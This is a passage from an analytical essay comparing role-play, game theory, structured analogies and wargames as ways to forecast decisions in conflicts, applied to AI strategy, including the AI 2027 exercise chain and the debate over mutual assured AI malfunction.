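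The same blog summary reports an objection by Gary Bolton, that designing a role-play requires game theory in the first place. Somebody does have to decide who the parties are, what each knows and what they can do, and these are also a modeller's first decisions. But the designers of these role-plays got most of that from newspaper reports, a television documentary and interviews. Bolton's point has more force for a conflict that has not happened yet, because no reporter has worked out who matters. (Bolton later contributed forecasts of his own for Green's three new conflicts.)

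### Thinking about a role and playing it

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested whether role-play helps simply because it makes people consider a party's point of view, which an analyst could do alone. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval college and 103 undergraduates to think through how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation before predicting its decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% expected by chance. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

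The benefit therefore seems to come from people in different roles responding to one another. Someone working alone has to imagine an offer, the reaction to it and the response to that reaction, and can go wrong at each step. In a group, the person playing the union leader hears the offer and reacts to it, perhaps with anger.

This result casts doubt on scenarios written by asking each month what the Chinese leadership would do next, because that is role thinking. The AI 2027 team's mistaken prediction about Chinese AI companies may be an example of role thinking failing, although the team also drew on tabletop exercises. The experiment doesn't test the parts of a scenario that don't depend on guessing anyone's reaction, such as a forecast of computing power.

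Knowing more about conflicts doesn't seem to make forecasts much more accurate. In a study described in INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time and students 29%, close to the game theorists' 31%. The abstract of *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports that experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

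Experts did improve when they used past cases systematically. With structured analogies, an expert lists similar conflicts, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to one of the options given for the current conflict. An administrator turns these answers into a forecast. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), Green found that these forecasts were right 45% of the time, compared with 62% for role-play. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) put the figure at 46%, rising to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

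The best analogies for AI may be nuclear arms control or earlier disputes over export controls. Some officials have worked on both, and asking them costs much less than running dozens of games. But nobody has direct experience of a race to build machines that outperform people at everything, so the 45% is a better guide than the 60%, and may still be too high.

People may also refuse to believe the results of a role-play. In the late 1990s, the New Zealand power company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival generators in a new electricity market. Their behaviour in the role-play conflicted so badly with their beliefs about the market that they ignored the results. One manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", as the company found out at its own expense. This is a single anecdote, recalled later, but it fits the experiments because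 the executives behaved differently in the role-play from how they had expected generators to behave when they only thought about the market.

### From pay disputes to AI

Green's experiments compare role-players' decisions with those of the real parties, whereas the randomised wargames about nuclear weapons and drones compare only one version of a game with another. This makes Green's work the best available support for using role-play to predict behaviour, but several differences limit how far it applies to AI strategy.

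A student who has never run a union still knows how people behave when they feel underpaid. Students or officials could probably draw on similar knowledge to play two governments bargaining over inspections. But they have no such knowledge of an AI that is more capable than they are and may want things no human wants. Green's results therefore give more support to role-playing the humans in an AI exercise than to role-playing the AI.

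Green's forecasters chose from a list that always included something close to the actual outcome. If a designer's list of possible outcomes for an AI crisis included the real one only half the time, a method that is right 62% of the time with a complete list would be right about 31% of the time, no better than the game theorists. Players who can propose any move may find an outcome that the designer missed, but Green didn't test open-ended role-play, so a planner would know little about how often such players are right.

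Each of Green's groups made one decision, usually within an hour. A tabletop exercise about AI covers a chain of decisions, and their chances of matching reality multiply, as they do for the steps of a scenario. If each decision had a 62% chance of matching, three in a row would all match only about 24% of the time. The opening move of an AI exercise is therefore better evidence of what governments would do than its ending.

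Green's experiments didn't test the rulings that a facilitator makes in an AI exercise. When nurses accept an offer, that settles the dispute, so no facilitator has to decide the outcome.

Designers of AI exercises could still copy this research by running the same scenario with many groups. A single role-play group was wrong 38% of the time on average, but the most common answer across groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts. An organisation that wants to know how a government would respond to the theft of an AI model would learn more from ten short games with the same opening than from one long game that branches into a different story each time it is run.

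Green and Armstrong both urged game theorists to repeat the comparison, and Armstrong complained that his requests for suitable conflicts had gone unanswered. No independent replication appears to have been published in the 24 years since. Predictions cannot be checked against the final outcome of the AI race, but they can be checked against smaller disputes about AI, which end all the time. Researchers could pick several that are still open, such as a negotiation over chip exports or a company's response to a regulator, and list the possible decisions before anyone knows the result. The game theorists would have to submit payoffs and a solved model, and the role-players would come from outside the field. If the methods were equally good, a given method would have only about a 3% chance of winning all five of five disputes.

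## Where the methods have been combined and where they have been confused

Green's experiments compared role-players with game theorists, but expert judgement and game theory can also be combined. Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for his work on game theory, developed the scenario bundle method with the political scientist Amos Perlmutter. He used it to turn the judgement of regional experts into a game that he could solve.

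### Scenario bundles

Nakamura and Okada (1978), in *国際関係の結果予測の展開形ゲーム*, trace the method to a week-long conference in Bad Salzuflen, West Germany, in October 1976. Eleven experts on politics, economics and military affairs considered how a crisis in the Persian Gulf might unfold. They listed 22 players, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, the superpowers and the Palestine Liberation Organization. In this method, experts rank each player's aims, such as gaining territory, and its fears, such as an attack by a neighbour. They also rank military strength, record who would defend whom, and decide which coalitions are realistic.

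The experts considered 46 opening moves and 13 internal events, such as revolutions and the deaths of rulers. From the plausible ones they built 14 scenario bundles. Each bundle is a tree that starts with a different move or event and branches wherever a player has a choice.

One tree starts when Saudi Arabia's government begins to care much more about its political position in the Gulf. The government can then take over the Emirates. After that, Iran and Saudi Arabia can sign a defence treaty under which Iran accepts the takeover. If they don't, Iran can intervene, and the United States can mediate.

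The experts worked backwards from the end of the tree. They thought the United States would mediate if Iran intervened, and that Iran, given this, would intervene rather than do nothing. Both Iran and Saudi Arabia would prefer the treaty to that outcome, so a takeover would lead to the treaty. Saudi Arabia therefore had to choose between a takeover that Iran would accept and leaving the Emirates alone.

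In an ordinary scenario, the author decides how Iran reacts. Here the experts state Iran's preferences, and its reaction follows from them. A critic can then ask which judgement the result depends on. If the United States would stay out, for example, Iran might not dare to intervene, and Saudi Arabia would have less reason to offer it a treaty. The result is conditional, and is a forecast only if the experts have ranked the preferences correctly.

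The experts need only rank the possible endings, not assign them numerical payoffs. Nakamura and Okada prove that each tree has exactly one solution if no player is ever indifferent between two endings. Many race models have several equilibria, and the trees avoid this only because the players move in turn and see every earlier move. A secret cyberattack on a data centre would break that rule.

The main criticism, which Nakamura and Okada raise themselves, is that the players may not all see the same game. Saudi Arabia might be considering an option that neither Iran nor the experts had thought of. Nakamura and Okada answer that chess and go masters cannot calculate perfect play either, but do well by approximating the game in their own way. This explains how a rough game tree could help a government choose its own move, but a forecast also requires the rival to be using much the same tree.

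In the original method an internal event can start a tree but cannot interrupt one. Less than three years after the conference, a revolution replaced the Iranian government whose aims and fears the experts had assessed. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis*, adapt the method for software that can update such judgements and record the source of each. They also distinguish between the path that follows from the players' preferences and the path experts consider most likely, since the two can differ. The size of the trees remains a problem, since five moves with four options each give 1,024 endings. Pitz and Ferraz warn that pruning a tree may remove unlikely but disastrous events.

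In the strategy+business interview *Reinhard Selten*, Selten says that people mostly follow routines based on what would have worked in the past. He didn't expect real people to reason backwards through a game tree. Before his team advised a company bidding for radio frequencies, it ran realistic auctions with students, and it based its advice on what the students did.

He also describes an experiment in which students earned much higher profits than professional wool buyers in a simulated wool auction. The professionals bid high out of habit, because their employers blame them most when the factory runs short of wool. Officials may bring similar habits to a wargame about AI. Those habits would make the game more useful for predicting what officials will do, but less useful for finding the best move.

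### Analytic narratives

An analytic narrative uses a game model to explain past events. The name comes from a 1998 book by Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast. *What Are Analytic Narratives?* (Mongin 2016) summarises Greif's study of medieval Genoa, a trading city where clans competed for power. Elected consuls governed the city from 1096. The clans kept the peace until 1164, then fought a civil war for thirty years under the same form of government. In 1194 the city appointed a podestà, a magistrate from outside Genoa, and peace returned.

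Historians had not explained why Genoa's clans stopped cooperating even though the political system had not changed. In Greif's model, two clans can trade together or fight for control of the city. Each arms itself to deter the other, using money it could have invested in joint voyages. The German emperor's threat to Genoa varies over time, and whichever clan controls the city bears the cost of any war with him. When the threat is high, control is worth less, so the clans can spend less on deterrence and more on trade. As the threat fades, each clan has more reason to seize power.

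Greif then adds the podestà to the game. If one clan attacks, the podestà can join the other clan and defeat the attacker, and the way the city pays him gives him a reason to do so. Neither clan gains by attacking, so the peace holds.

The history supplies the players and the order of events, and the model explains the one change the history left unexplained. Mongin thinks analytic narratives are most useful when they focus on such gaps. A scenario writer could likewise solve a small model for the month when the plot depends on whether China keeps a treaty. The writer would then have to state China's payoffs, which the incentive check in scenario scrutiny leaves to judgement.

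Greif knew what had happened in Genoa before he built his model, and someone who knows the outcome can usually find a factor that fits it. He partly answered this by comparing Genoa with other Italian cities. Mongin adds that moves such as "challenge" and "retaliate" don't correspond in any simple way to what the clans did. The political theorist Jon Elster was harsher, calling the book "a case of excessive ambition" in *Rational Choice History* (2000). According to Hedoin (2017), Elster attacked its commitment to rational choice theory, while another critic, Clark, objected that the method relies on factors nobody can observe or measure and cannot produce testable results. These objections are more serious for a story set in 2030, because its author has no equivalent of the other Italian cities to check it against.

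### A chain of games and scenarios

Work on AI strategy usually combines the methods less formally. Somebody runs a wargame, an author draws on it to write a scenario, and other people then play a wargame based on that scenario, as happened with AI 2027.

| Step | What it took from earlier steps | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 tabletop exercises | Nothing, as the chain starts here | Players' choices and facilitators' rulings |
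| AI 2027 (April 2025) | Ideas from the exercises | Trends, the authors' judgement and comments from more than 100 people |
| The AI 2027 tabletop exercise | The scenario's general situation | New players' choices |
| AGI × Animals (September 2025) | The exercise's format | A new opening scenario and 19 leaders of the animal movement |

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a game adapted from the AI 2027 exercise. Sentient Futures, an organisation that wants the future to go well for animals as well as people, first ran the exercise unchanged, then wrote a version about animals and revised it for a three-hour game in Warsaw. The Warsaw game opens in January 2029, with American companies racing ahead and China exporting an AI-run system for farming caged chickens. After the second of four rounds, the players learned that American laboratories had built AGI. A pause agreement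 soon collapsed, China stockpiled food, and by the final round the players seemed close to a world war. Sentient Futures reports that all its runs ended in escalation between the United States and China.

AI Futures Project gave early guidance on the game, and Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's authors, helped with it. The opening also put the two countries in competition before anyone had made a move. For both reasons, the game's agreement with AI 2027 is weak evidence that an AI race leads to conflict.

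Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that rapid AI progress would bring the United States and China close to war. Suppose also that an exercise has an 80% chance of ending in escalation if this is true and 40% if it is false. If the exercise ends in escalation, the odds double from 1:4 to 1:2. A second exercise ending the same way doubles them again only if it comes from a separate source.

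| Evidence | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| One exercise that ends in escalation | 33% |
| Two reports of that same exercise | 33% |
| Two exercises, the later of which has a 50% chance of merely reproducing the earlier result | 39% |
| Two exercises from separate sources | 50% |

In the fourth row, the later exercise escalates with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is false, so seeing it escalate multiplies the odds of the claim by only about 1.3. A reader who treated all four steps of the AI 2027 chain as separate sources would raise the claim's probability from 20% to 80%.

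A result that differs from its source in the chain is more informative than one that agrees with it, because the differing result can't have been copied. If the later exercise had ended peacefully, the reader's estimate would have dropped from 33% to 14%, whether or not the exercise was partly a copy.

For the same reason, the most informative parts of the animal game are the ones that draw least on AI 2027. In the game, vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for animal farming, and the strike worked until AGI made them replaceable. When the European Union blocked the Chinese chicken for breaking its rules, China offered a cage-free version. Animal advocates can examine both possibilities without deciding how likely a war is. For the claim about conflict, Intelligence Rising is a better second source because its designers began work in 2017, although many of its players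 also came from circles worried about AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Strategists can also use the language of games without playing or solving one, as in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), where the threat of sabotage deters a bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, meaning that it follows from the present situation without any treaty. They describe responses that escalate from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

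The prediction that states would respond this way is a behaviour claim. Hendrycks and colleagues also make a policy claim, that governments can make the standoff safer by agreeing on the steps of the ladder, building unfortified data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

For the threat to deter a state, its rivals must notice the project in time and be able and willing to stop it. The state must know this and stand to lose something by carrying on. The attack also must not start a war worse than the danger it removes.

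Three researchers at RAND dispute several of these conditions. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it may as well continue. A small model shows when they are right. Let a successful bid be worth 100 and giving up be worth 0. Rivals stop the project with probability *s*, and this leaves the state worse off by *k* than if it had given up. Going ahead is then worth

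100(1 − *s*) − *ks*

and the state gives up only if *k* is greater than 100(1 − *s*)/*s*.

| Chance that rivals stop the project | Extra loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 73% | 37 |
| 90% | 11 |
| 99% | 1 |

If the extra loss, *k*, is zero, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, a threat works only if sabotage is certain. If sabotage is nearly certain, a small extra loss is enough. But sabotage requires rivals to notice, decide to act and succeed. If each step has a 90% chance, the overall probability, *s*, is only 73%, and the extra loss has to be more than a third of the prize.

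Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if nobody attacked it. That expense does make going ahead less attractive, but it may look small to a government that expects to dominate the world, even though Hendrycks and colleagues put the total cost of an underground project in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because the threats would slow the state down and reveal its intentions. This is easier to defend than the claim that MAIM deters such a state, but it is a weaker claim.

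David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to stop a determined state. He also thinks governments may lack the foresight to act, and that AI could go from automating its own research to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks as part of their job, and that most projections have this change taking months to years. The agencies' work shows that states would be prepared to attack, but not that a leader would order it. AI 2027 gives a range of ten weeks to five years for a similar change, which mostly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, though ten weeks would still leave little time to detect the change, agree on a response and carry it out.

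They suggest fully autonomous AI research as the line a state must not cross. But companies are automating their research gradually, and Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage. An outsider may not be able to tell when research goes from mostly to fully automated. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would count, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons not to.

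Secrecy creates another difficulty, because hidden sabotage is safer for the attacker, but engineers who blame a software bug will fix the bug and start again. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of a training run are hard to predict even without a fault, which helps to hide sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival can learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line, but that is true only if the rival knows it has been attacked.

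Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that poor intelligence would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right on the second point, but it doesn't show that their measures reduce the danger more than other policies would. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

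*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. This conflicts with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. In the model above, resilience lowers *s* and so weakens the threat of sabotage. A government with resilient data centres also has less reason to attack early for fear of losing them, an effect the model leaves out.

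Researchers could test each condition, though not all by the same method:

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Rivals notice the project in time | Technical evidence on how fast automated research speeds up and what outsiders can detect |
| Sabotage works, and the project can't quickly recover | Technical evidence, such as authorised attacks on a company's own systems |
| Leaders order the sabotage | Randomised wargames that vary how certain the intelligence is |
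| The threatened state gives up | A model to find when it should, and wargames to see whether people do |
| Sabotage doesn't start a wider war | Wargames with live teams on both sides, though the evidence would be weak |

Wargames can't replace technical evidence about whether sabotage would work. A team told that sabotage has a 90% chance of success will probably believe it, as teams did with their exploits in the nuclear experiment. Formal models have the same limit. Tan's model of pre-emption, for instance, can show what a credible threat of sabotage would change, but not whether a real threat is credible.

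### Schedules, forecasts and proofs

Readers often take a result as a stronger claim than it was meant to be. The newspapers that reported a retreat from AI 2027, for example, had treated it as a schedule. Its title does include a year, but in the introduction Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story "one of many possible futures" and compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. A company that treats 2027 as a deadline may rush decisions that could have waited. If the year passes quietly, it may wrongly conclude that the danger was imaginary.

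Sentient Futures states that the results of the animal game are a starting point for exploring strategies, not a prediction, and that they are only as good as the players' ability to model their characters. One reader nevertheless took the results for a forecast, thanking the organisers for their "incredibly in-depth forecasting".

The organisers also go further than their disclaimer when their report advises advocates to avoid making enemies of powerful actors, partly because relationships with AI companies proved essential for funding during the game. This idea is reasonable to investigate, but a few runs of one game can't show that it would work. The organisers also note that a donor in their game tried to assassinate the American president the day before the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated. They say only that such events now seem less implausible, which is fair, because the game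 did not predict his death.

A statement about a game model is easily mistaken for a proof about the world. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a post on LessWrong, calls MAIM "demonstrably false" because it doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium. But Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random. The objection must therefore be that deterrence is not an equilibrium, and whether it is one depends on the payoffs. In the small model above, giving up is the best choice only for some values of *s* and *k*. The post may be right that MAIM would be unstable, but showing this for real states requires evidence about those states.

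Selten treated perfect rationality and actual human decisions as separate subjects. He told strategy+business that his work on perfect rationality was about what a "mythical hero" with no mental limits would do, and that only empirical evidence counts in the end on the question of how people decide. He still thought simple games were worth studying, because people who know many of them develop better intuition about complicated situations.

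The prisoner's dilemma has caused similar confusion about the AI race. Given the payoff table in *Against racing to AGI*, each country provably does better by racing. But the paper uses the table only to present the reasoning of people who want the United States to race, and says that no race to AGI was under way when the paper was published in 2025.

Many American leaders talk as though the table were accurate. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If China had the payoffs in the table and its leaders understood them, it should be racing. Perhaps its leaders value the outcomes differently, doubt that superintelligence is close, or are hiding their efforts. American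 officials would need good intelligence about China to find out which.
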